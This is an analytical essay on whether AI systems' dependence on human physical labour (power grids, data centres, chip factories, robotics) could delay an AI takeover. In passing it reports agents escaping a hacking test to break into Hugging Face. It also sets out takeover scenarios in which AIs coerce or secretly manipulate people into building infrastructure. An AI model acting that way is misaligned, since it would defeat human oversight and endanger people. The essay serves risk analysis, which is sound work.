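# The gap between digital and physical capability in AI takeover scenarios, and whether it could delay human disempowerment

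## What the gap is, and what it might delay

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's main decisions against the will of humans. In most accounts of how this might happen, an AI starts by writing software, breaking into networks, earning money and persuading people. These are digital capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do through computers and networks alone. Physical capability is what the system can do to physical objects by directing machines, without human labor, and so far AI systems have much less of it. An AI with free access to the internet would still depend on people to repair the plants that supply its electricity and to staff the factories that make its chips. It might design a better chip and then have to wait for people to build it.

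Some people take comfort from this dependence, though their argument is much stronger for some outcomes than for others. If AI systems cannot mine, repair, manufacture or experiment without people, perhaps they cannot get rid of people, or even overrule them for long. That would give humans years to notice and fix problems before robots can do this work.

### Disempowerment, self-sufficiency and extinction

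Writers on AI takeover often conflate three outcomes. *Disempowerment* is the state in which humans can no longer correct, replace or switch off the AI systems that run things, whether or not anyone dies. *Self-sufficient AI* is AI with enough chips, power, factories and robots to survive and keep growing if every human died. Neither necessarily leads to the third outcome, *human extinction*.

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes killing everyone from ruling the world. An AI without robots could kill everyone, but it would not survive either. It could also rule the world without robots by forcing living humans to work for it. It would need machinery that runs without humans only if it were to rule a world with no humans in it.

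So the gap can deter an AI from causing extinction only if its goals require it to keep running. Most goals do, since an AI without electricity can't achieve anything further. But the gap won't deter an AI that overestimates how long its power supply will last, or one whose goals require nothing after the attack.

The gap is linked to self-sufficient AI by definition, because AI systems become self-sufficient when they no longer need people to do physical work. This could happen without any hostile act or takeover, if companies automated mines, power stations and chip factories for profit and kept full control of the result.

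It is harder to say whether the gap would delay disempowerment. Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and that has not by itself stopped them from ruling. Workers could in principle cut the power to the data centres, but they would have to realise that they should, agree to do it, and carry it out against an AI that held whatever money, weapons and communications it had gained by then. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

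The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects robots to take far longer than Cotra does, and he grants much the same point in their joint interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He can imagine a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do. He hopes that nobody would put up with it. He may be right, but that depends on how people would behave, and slow progress in robotics does not support his hope.

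The most alarmed warnings of late 2026 only make sense if these events are kept apart. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, on a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano sees a potential takeover within six to twelve months. Mother Jones called the six-month version an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in years. None of the forecasts covered here has robots running the chip factories within six months, so a takeover on that schedule would have to keep human workers in place or find some way around needing robots.

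### The definition of self-sufficient AI

Cotra published her post on January 5, 2026, during a dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. She thought the term was too vague to be worth arguing over and proposed a different milestone, "a completely self-sufficient AI population". She defines this as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure" that would let the AIs "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if all humans died at once. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that can build and maintain that industry.

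The word "indefinitely" means that the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running, make more of it, and find new materials and sources of power when the old ones ran out. A data centre that ran for some months without people would not meet this standard. Software improvements could provide some growth at first, because smaller and more efficient models fit more copies onto the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which growth would require mining, building and generating more power.

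Cotra's definition depends on what machinery exists at the time as well as how intelligent the AI is. Suppose an AI could operate robots well enough to maintain a power grid, but humans still did that work and few such robots existed. If all humans then died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed, though Cotra leaves open that it might find a way. She also expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do much of the labour, people still do odd jobs, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace.

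Because the milestone depends so heavily on deployment, it arguably measures business decisions as much as AI. Cotra sees this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their operations as soon as AIs can do the work, though regulation and physical bottlenecks might add a couple of years. Someone who expects automation to take much longer disagrees with her about the future, which is more useful to discover than a disagreement about what "AGI" means.

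Cotra wants this milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either, so anyone describing a scenario in which misaligned AIs (AIs with goals at odds with human ones) wipe out humanity and carry on has to explain how they became self-sufficient first. An AI attempting a takeover would also be taking steps towards greater self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. But Cotra says that work on alignment and control should not wait for the milestone. AIs could manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure for them, possibly in secret.

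In the interview with Lee, she calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggests weaker ones, such as those based on how many people a given AI population needs and how skilled they must be. She guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the machines running, and the gap would lose most of its protection against extinction well before the last human job disappeared. She thinks one of these weaker milestones will matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency, and this seems right.

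### Where the dispute came from

The best-known early takeover stories had almost no gap between digital and physical capability. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and many of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, the AI closes the gap with molecular nanotechnology, proposed molecule-sized machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* explains why nanomachines suited takeover scenarios so well. They would be too small to notice, need no human staff, multiply within days, and give the AI its own computing hardware and energy supply. Ordinary robots have none of these advantages. People can see a robot factory going up and attack it before it is finished. Until then, the AI depends on an electricity grid and a few data centres, which humans can bomb, sabotage or switch off.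 The essay also sketches a takeover without nanotechnology, in which an AI gains power in one country through human puppets and builds its robots there. It allows about a year for the building but gives no calculation to support that figure.

Critics have mostly disputed the timing. Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at walking pace. Six years before the interview, the robots worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, although as far as Lee can tell the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Reliability, repairs and thin margins seem to have been enough to hold them back. Lee says Waymo's driverless taxis also work but will still take years to spread, because factories and regulatory approval take time. He accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some route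 to self-sufficiency eventually, but he thinks the route could require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

Cotra answers that present humanoid robots are probably limited mainly by their brains, not their bodies. If so, progress in AI would carry over to robotics. She also won't rule out that a superintelligent AI could bypass robots by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She and Lee disagree about how quickly AI systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology. This largely explains why she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while his median estimate is fifty. They disagree about how long each step would take and whether intelligence can shorten it, but neither says self-sufficient AI is impossible.

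### Digital capability at the end of 2026

While that argument went on, digital capability grew very quickly. METR tracks it with a "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated that August and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

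Evidence emerged in the autumn that AI systems were speeding up their own development. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They attributed most of the speedup to AI, with human researchers still in charge of the process. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In early December, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, three US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and large technology companies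 joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption. The details were still unclear when he wrote.

Results from everyday work are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast growth, but from a much lower base than a 16-hour horizon would suggest. The discrepancy is larger when AI has to succeed reliably. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The figure for Mythos Preview on METR's chart is four hours.

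The horizons are also rough measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about how long humans take hardly changed the doubling time but could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. Going from three minutes to thirty, for example, is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

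AI progress also depends on the kind of task. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker at work that called for judgment. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer at once, and less well when success is vague or slow to confirm. Breaking into a computer system is probably easy to check, but deciding which experiment to run next is not, nor is finding out whether a new factory process will hold up for a year. So the fastest-growing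 digital skills may not be the ones that would do most to close the gap.

Robots have no comparable autonomy. Manufacturers produce humanoid robots by the thousand, but Cotra calls them "not very useful right now". Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots* describes the development of robots as more gradual than that of chatbots.

Whether the gap would delay human disempowerment depends on what work machines would have to take over before AI systems could do without people, and how fast they could take it over with robots or more exotic technology. It also depends on what an AI could get done through people in the meantime. How much a delay would help depends on what humans could do with it. They might use the years to keep control, or they might still lose it later.

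## What AI systems need people for today

Today's AI systems need some workers to keep them running from hour to hour, and others to replace them when they wear out and build more of them. An AI could do without the second group for much longer. If every human vanished tonight, most data centres would probably lose their electricity supply within about a day. Chip factories would stop too, but the chips already installed could keep working for years if they had power. The same difference in timing exists throughout the AI production stack, meaning everything needed to make and run AI systems, from mines and power plants to chip factories and data centres.

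### Power plants and the grid

In 2004 a reader of The Straight Dope, a column that answers odd questions, asked how long he would have electricity after a zombie apocalypse. SDStaff Una answered seriously in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* Una had spent many months in power plant control rooms around the world, and consulted nuclear plant operators and other experts.

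Coal plants need the most human attention. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold enough for between eight hours and a little over a day. With nobody driving the bulldozers, a plant may start losing power in two to four hours. Even a plant with plenty of coal has a critical alarm that an operator must respond to every one to three hours on average. Una estimates that other kinds of plant would last longer.

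| Power source | If everyone left at once | If operators had warning and stayed at work |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many plants shut down within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days of coal on site, perhaps six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | A day or two for plants with a steam stage, longer for simpler turbines; pipelines hold pressure for one to three days | Vulnerable, because most plants store little or no gas |
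| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A year or more, until the plant needs new fuel |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part failed or wore out |

The grid would fail sooner than many of the plants connected to it. Control room operators have to keep generation and demand in balance around the clock. When a plant drops out, voltage falls along the nearby transmission lines, and automatic devices disconnect further sections to protect them. National Geographic compares this sequence to falling dominoes. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though operators were working to contain the failure. SDStaff Una expected that if nobody were doing that work, scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. A few places near hydroelectric dams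 might keep power longer.

These are one engineer's informed guesses, and no utility is going to test them by withdrawing all its staff. They also describe the grid of 2004, when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Coal's share has fallen a lot since then, so fewer plants depend on bulldozers and more depend on gas pipelines. That change might keep the grid running some hours or a couple of days longer.

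The COVID-19 pandemic was the nearest thing to a test of how the power grid would run without enough staff, though grid operators went to great lengths to prevent a shortage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, warned that losing too many staff could make it impossible to serve customers safely, according to E&E News' *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst*. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) describes how PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, turned a training simulator into a third control room. PJM isolated a group of dispatchers there for 11 weeks in 2020, so that a full shift would be available if the virus spread among the others, and isolated dispatchers again that winter. Control room operators are highly specialised, and a utility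 can't quickly train new ones.

But an AI might find the people who run power grids easier to replace than most. About 90% of PJM's employees worked remotely during the pandemic, and dispatchers work largely through screens and communication links. A capable AI could plausibly take over much of this work with digital capability alone.

An AI system could not repair the lines itself. In an earlier article in his newsletter *Understanding AI*, Lee pointed out that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground fibre optic cables. There are also too few people to do this sort of work. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that 60% of the energy companies it surveyed were short of labour, and Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast* lists electricians, pipefitters, lineworkers and plant operators among the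 scarcest workers.

The 24-hour figure may be too short for the most important case, an AI that plans to do without humans, because it would presumably prepare first. SDStaff Una also considered a slow catastrophe, in which operators who see trouble coming would cut off whole districts to reduce demand, split the grid into islands so that one failing plant didn't bring down the others, and disable alarms that shut plants down for minor reasons. An AI in control of the grid could make many of the same decisions. But the longer times in the table also depend on people staying at the plants to deal with whatever breaks, and an AI without robots would not have those people. Its best option would probably be a data centre next to a hydroelectric dam, cut off from everything else, which might keep running for weeks or perhaps months.

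Fuel eventually runs out everywhere except at the dams. Nuclear plants refuel every 18 to 24 months, which takes hundreds of specialised workers (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025, *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*). Coal plants depend on miners. CIDRAP's *Pandemic influenza, electricity, and coal supply chain* urged the US government to put miners and the workers who support them in the highest priority group for drugs and vaccines during a pandemic, because having too few miners could cause a shortage of electricity.

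### Data centres

When the grid fails, a data centre with backup generators can run until their fuel runs out. Delivering more fuel requires drivers, depots and refineries. Mulhall and colleagues warn that after a catastrophe, operators without priority contracts may not get fuel even when people are still around to deliver it.

The computers also have to stay cool. Large data centres use millions of gallons of cooling water a day, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and two-thirds of the new ones in the United States since 2022 are in places where water is already scarce. The power plants that supply them use far more water than the data centres themselves. So an AI depends on waterworks as well as power stations, and waterworks need staff to treat water, repair mains and keep pumps running. About a third of US water utilities had staff shortages that affected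 their operations during COVID-19.

Servers, fans, pumps and power supplies in a data centre fail one at a time, and technicians replace them from a stock of spares. Without technicians, a data centre that still had power and cooling would lose capacity gradually. An AI could shift its work onto the machines that still ran, and any robots it had could scavenge parts from the broken ones.

Human error played a part in more than 70% of the data centre outages in one survey that Mulhall and colleagues cite. An unattended data centre would avoid those mistakes, but nobody would be there to fix the failures that still happened. The survey doesn't show which effect would be larger, and the answer probably depends on how long the data centre has to keep running.

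Data centres also need cables to reach one another. Roughly 600 submarine cable systems carry about 99% of internet traffic between continents, according to Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026). People on ships repair these cables today. Enough unrepaired breaks would divide one worldwide population of AIs into several isolated ones, though they would not switch off the data centres at either end.

### Chip factories, mines and transport

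An AI that solved all of this would still have only the chips it started with. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that to make more chips of roughly today's kind, robots would have to extract very pure quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines.

Each of these steps has its own suppliers. Globaia's *AI Chain* maps about 400 sites that the AI supply chain depends on, including mines, factories and research offices. A few matter far more than their size suggests, such as Spruce Pine in North Carolina, which produces high-purity quartz, and Veldhoven in the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. A chip factory that lost its toolmakers could keep running at first, but it would have no supplier for new machines or many of the replacement parts for old ones, and its output would fall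 as its machines wore out.

The map shows places but not workers, and it is unclear where such a map should end. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, pointed out that the stack includes mining ores and moving materials as well as making chips, and she found it hard to separate the industries that serve AI from the rest of the economy. A chip factory needs chemicals, the chemical plant needs valves, and the valve maker needs steel and lorry drivers. The companies with the strongest reasons to automate are near the top of this chain. A firm that makes cheap valves has much less reason to replace its staff with robots, even though the AI would still need the valves.

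Cotra answers that nobody will have to automate the valve factory separately. She expects general-purpose robots to take over most of the remaining physical jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. If she is wrong about such robots, thousands of small suppliers would become a serious obstacle, because each would need its own machine and few of those machines would be worth the expense.

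### What chip workers know

Good robots might not be enough either. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could easily take decades to restart the factories. Much of what these workers know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is not written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after very specific things, he says, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

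The billions of people left behind in Lee's story have the dexterity to make chips but can't do it because they lack the knowledge. This suggests that an AI with excellent robots could be stuck in the same way. However, Lee's "decades" is a guess about an event that has never happened, and he says he doesn't know enough about the industry to hold a strong view.

Cotra replies that AI systems will already have learned these skills, because companies can make money by training them on what the Taiwanese worker does. She expects factories and software to be automated side by side over the coming years, while the experts are still there. She also argues that very capable AIs may not need to inherit the knowledge, since they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and work out the rest by experiment.

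Lee questions the first reply on commercial grounds. Replacing the staff at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would save thousands of salaries, but he doubts it would make the factories run much faster. Cotra says the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and she doesn't expect it to expand fast enough to meet demand. Collier adds that a shortage of trained people keeps coming up in discussions of moving chip production to the United States. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. But if companies struggle to transfer expertise from Taiwanese workers to American ones, he argues, tacit knowledge may be the bottleneck, and automating routine tasks would do little to remove it.

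Lee suspects that most routine work inside chip factories is already automated, and that people remain because machines break down, often at night, and few people know how to fix them. If so, counting workers would be a misleading way to measure how much a factory needs people, since it could cut nine-tenths of its staff and still depend completely on the rest. Cotra and Lee don't have the figures to settle this. Cotra suggests finding out how automated TSMC and the various steps of power production are now, then tracking whether machines do a larger share of the work over the next few years.

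Cotra's first reply is convincing if automation comes before any takeover, because companies would have years to record what their staff do, and the staff would be paid to help. The reply is much weaker for an AI that seized power next year, which would face something close to Lee's imaginary case if it lost the workers. Such an AI could still learn by trial and error, as Cotra's second reply suggests, but doing so in a chip factory uses up wafers and time, and the AI would need working power plants throughout. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep the engineers alive and at work.

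### How many people it takes

Cotra guesses, without a count, that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She wants someone to work out how many human bodies, machines and power plants it takes to keep a population of millions of AIs going, and how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She would then like to track that number over time.

Lee accepts her rough figure for the present, but he doubts that it could shrink to thousands, even with millions of robots doing most of the physical work. A robot might do 99% of a job and still need a person for the last 1%, and that remaining work is scattered around the world. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If a necessary material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be on call at that mine. If 30 million people support AI today, 1% of their work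 would occupy 300,000 people full-time, but more would be needed because the person at the mine can't also be on call in Taiwan. Lee says the total might be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions.

Employment figures provide only a loose check on these guesses. About 76 million people worked in energy worldwide in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025), and Power Peak Digest puts the number in electricity generation, transmission, distribution and storage at 22.6 million. Data centres use only a small share of the electricity these workers supply, but running a grid just for data centres would take more than that share of the workers, because the lines to a data centre need maintaining whether or not they also serve a city.

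Mulhall and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated how many energy workers would be needed to keep producing protective masks in an extreme pandemic. The factories and their supporting services used about 0.5% of US energy. The researchers assumed that the factories would need between 1% and 10% of US energy workers, to allow for parts of the network depending on one another.

Their main estimate is the closest thing to the count Cotra wants, although they were answering a different question. They found that the United States would need 27 million workers on site to keep society functioning at a basic level, with a 90% confidence interval of 14 to 48 million. Many of these people grow food or care for the sick and have no direct connection to AI. They still belong in the count for as long as AI depends on human workers, because those workers need food and medical care. But the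 estimate covers only one country and the first three months of a crisis, and it mostly leaves out suppliers further up the chain, where much of the chip industry's dependence lies. It therefore makes "tens of millions" look reasonable but doesn't confirm it.

The number of people AI systems need might also fall faster than the number of jobs left to automate, because farmers and nurses are needed partly to support other workers. When a robot replaces a lineworker, there is one fewer person to feed, house and treat.

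Even for a single power plant, operators have not always known the minimum number of staff they need. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, found that many plants' emergency plans covered staffing before the pandemic, but usually only for short events, and they did not necessarily include a minimum. An estimate for the entire AI production stack would have to start with thousands of minimums for individual facilities.

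### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes three thresholds based on how much output a sector would lose without humans, which a headcount doesn't show. A sector reaches the first, *adequacy*, when machines alone can produce something, however slowly and badly, so that removing all the humans would reduce output by less than 100%.

Cotra's example is farming. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers so productive that yields would probably fall by well over 90% if they had to go back to medieval tools. But if no human could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000. Farming is therefore highly mechanised but still not adequate in her sense. The losses from removing the machines and from removing the people can add up to more than 100%, because each makes the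 other more productive.

At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow a sector down more than removing the humans would, though people might still be better at many tasks. At *supremacy*, removing the humans would increase output. Chess has reached this point, since the best a human partner can now do is agree with every move the computer suggests.

Cotra applies the thresholds to both AI research and AI production. She thinks research is already close to adequacy, but production clearly isn't, since without people most of the power would be gone in a day. In her view, AI research would reach supremacy first and produce AIs that learn new skills from far less data. Getting production through the three thresholds would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough actuators, the machine parts that move things or apply force. Lee's examples of the scattered 1% and the vanished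 chip workers are both reasons to think this description understates the work involved.

Adequacy is also harder to reach in production than it sounds, because every layer of the stack has to work. If machines could run the mines, chip factories and data centres by themselves but could not repair power lines, total output would fall to zero once the lines came down. A company can therefore save a great deal of money by automating nine layers out of ten without making the AI any less dependent on people.

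If every layer did become adequate, the AI population might survive, but it would not necessarily grow. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year while a fifth of the chips wear out. The factories must then make 1.2 new chips a year for each one in use, 1 for growth and 0.2 for replacement. If humans disappeared, output could fall by about 83% and still replace every chip that failed. If it fell by 95%, the stock would shrink to about 30% of its original size and then level off. Both cases count as adequate, but the AI population would grow, as self-sufficiency requires, only if output fell by less than about 83%. This calculation also leaves out wear on the factories, mines and power plants themselves.

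Cotra warns that AIs could reach adequacy in AI research without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely manage it. Adequacy in production could also go unnoticed, and testing for it would be far riskier. A company can leave AI agents alone with a research project for a week, but nobody will withdraw every worker from a power grid to see whether the machines can run it.

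## What robots can do with their hands and bodies

A robot that replaces the lineworkers and technicians who keep AI running has to handle unfamiliar objects and places. Ordinary factory robots are stronger and more precise than any human arm, but they can't do this. Engineers program every motion in advance, so the parts must arrive in the same position each time. The robots that might take over the remaining jobs learn their movements from examples.

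### How a general-purpose robot works

Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a model trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further to produce movements (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). One of the best documented is π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*).

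The robot has up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. The model receives their images from the past few seconds, the current position of each joint, and a written instruction such as "peel vegetables". A second model breaks the instruction into smaller steps, such as picking up the peeler. An image generator can draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which helps when words don't convey how to grip something. The main model produces the next 50 arm movements, which take about one second on most of the company's robots. A simple controller turns these movements into motor commands. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements before switching to a new batch based on newer images.

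π0.7 works from cameras and joint positions, without measuring touch directly. Some robot hands have pressure sensors, but π0.7's robots have simple grippers with two parallel jaws.

Most of the training examples come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the camera images and the arm movements. The model learns to predict the movements from the images. A robot that only imitates can't do better than the people it copies, and its small errors build up, so Physical Intelligence has added practice. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the robot attempts a task many times while people record which attempts succeed and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second model learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. The main model then trains on both good and bad movements, with labels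 showing which ones brought the robot closer to success than expected. When the robot is put to work, the main model is instructed to produce the good kind.

Practice more than doubled the robots' output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. After each had practised its own job, one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging.

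### Why movement data is scarce

Language models had a large head start over robot models because the internet was already full of text, while no comparable record existed of how people's joints move during everyday tasks. According to Kadam and Parsa, Physical Intelligence trained an early model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is little more than a year of continuous movement. Newer models use tens of thousands of hours, and at least one developer saw steady gains as it increased its training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

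Collecting more training data for robots is slow and expensive. A language model can get a maths problem wrong a million times without damaging anything, but when a robot drops a plate, someone has to replace it and clean up. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes how Google ran an "arm farm" where robots practised around the clock, and then closed it.

The variety of a robot's training data also matters at least as much as the amount. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse at new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. So another 10,000 hours of data on folding shirts would probably do little to help a robot replace a pump.

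Developers have started using videos of people at work, which are much cheaper to collect. The start-up Nature Will (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a model for controlling robot hands on more than a million hours of first-person human data. If that is true, the amount of data may soon stop being the problem. But video shows where a hand went, not how hard it pressed or which motor commands would make a robot do the same.

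Simulation can supply as many scenes as developers need, with no risk of breaking anything, and it is already good enough for much of the testing. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the team ran over 90% of its test episodes during development in simulation, after checking that simulated and real robots ranked competing models in much the same order. The team still needed real robots to find out how well a model performed.

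A simulation leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* collects several examples. Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk on almost every surface, then found a textured carpet that tripped it. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had slowly flexed out of position. Fetch Robotics' warehouse simulation wrongly assumed that people would always walk to the nearest robot. An AI could build better simulators than these companies had, but a person or machine would still have to discover unexpected problems like the carpet in the real world.

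### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new. They add that with so much data it is hard to be sure which tasks are new.

A person can also talk π0.7 through a job that is too long for it to do alone. In one test, a person told the robot each step of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task that was not in its robot data. The researchers then trained a second model on those instructions, and the robot could do the job without the person. No one had to teleoperate the robot. A capable language model could presumably give the instructions too, which would let an AI teach robots new jobs without human demonstrations of the movements.

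Skills can also transfer from one robot to another. The researchers had collected shirt-folding data only on small, light arms, but π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time when folding shirts with a pair of longer, heavier industrial arms. Ten expert teleoperators, who had averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

The Gemini Robotics Team found similar transfer among three very different robots, including a humanoid, on a benchmark of 230 tasks. The humanoid had the least data of its own and gained the most from the other robots' data. But the team's technique for sharing skills helped the humanoid less than it helped the other robots, perhaps because its body differed too much from theirs. This matters for Cotra's forecast, which depends on general-purpose robots doing the jobs that nobody automates separately.

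In all these cases a company was testing its own product. Results were weaker in a public test called PhAIL, although it covers only freely available models. In the test, an arm with a gripper moves items from one bin to another. *Introducing PhAIL* describes hundreds of runs per model, with an operator who doesn't know which model is in control. In April 2026 the best of four models worked at 5% of human speed and needed human help about every four minutes, according to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026).

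The research institute Epoch AI estimates that robots are generally three to ten times slower than people, but notes that they can partly compensate by working longer. A robot working 20 hours a day at those speeds does as much as a person does in two to seven hours. Epoch AI considers lack of generality a bigger problem than speed, because most demonstrations show a robot tuned for one task in one setting.

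### Language models at the controls

An AI that already had great digital capability might not need a specialised robot model. Anthropic tested a modest version of this idea in August 2025. It divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). The team with access to Anthropic's model Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

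Less than a year later, Claude could do most of the programming itself. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the programming in three trials, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the prompt and approved commands. In under ten minutes, the model finished the four tasks that both human teams had completed, which had taken the faster team three hours. Two small teams of beginners are a weak basis for comparison, but the change in Claude is hard to dismiss. Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

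Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot dog behind the ball and knock the ball roughly towards home, but it didn't control the push well enough. People using a joystick had managed this with some practice, by noticing when the ball went off course and adjusting. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that worked. So the dog's body was good enough, and the failure came from how the model controlled it.

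An older test with a robot vacuum cleaner had a similar result. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best language model of late 2025 completed 40% of a set of simple office errands, such as finding a package of butter, while people working under the same conditions completed 95%.

Newer models can control a robot arm's position directly, without a specialised model to carry out their instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Nvidia tested it on simulated handling tasks without first training it on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports a success rate of 74.8%, against 51% for the best specialised model on the public leaderboard. This result suggests that enough general intelligence may partly make up for the shortage of movement data.

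Astra was also very slow and expensive. Its best method cost about $36 per successful task. A cheaper method scored 66.3% and cost about $2, but the model took more than 18 seconds on average to decide what to do next, which is too slow to catch a falling glass. Specialised models need only milliseconds. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes roboticists who expect robots to keep a small model on board for quick reactions and for when the internet connection fails.

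Astra's average score also hides a weakness. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, it excelled at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The firm Artificial Analysis found much the same pattern in a November test with a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine language models in the test steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between the robot's palms, without using the fingers.

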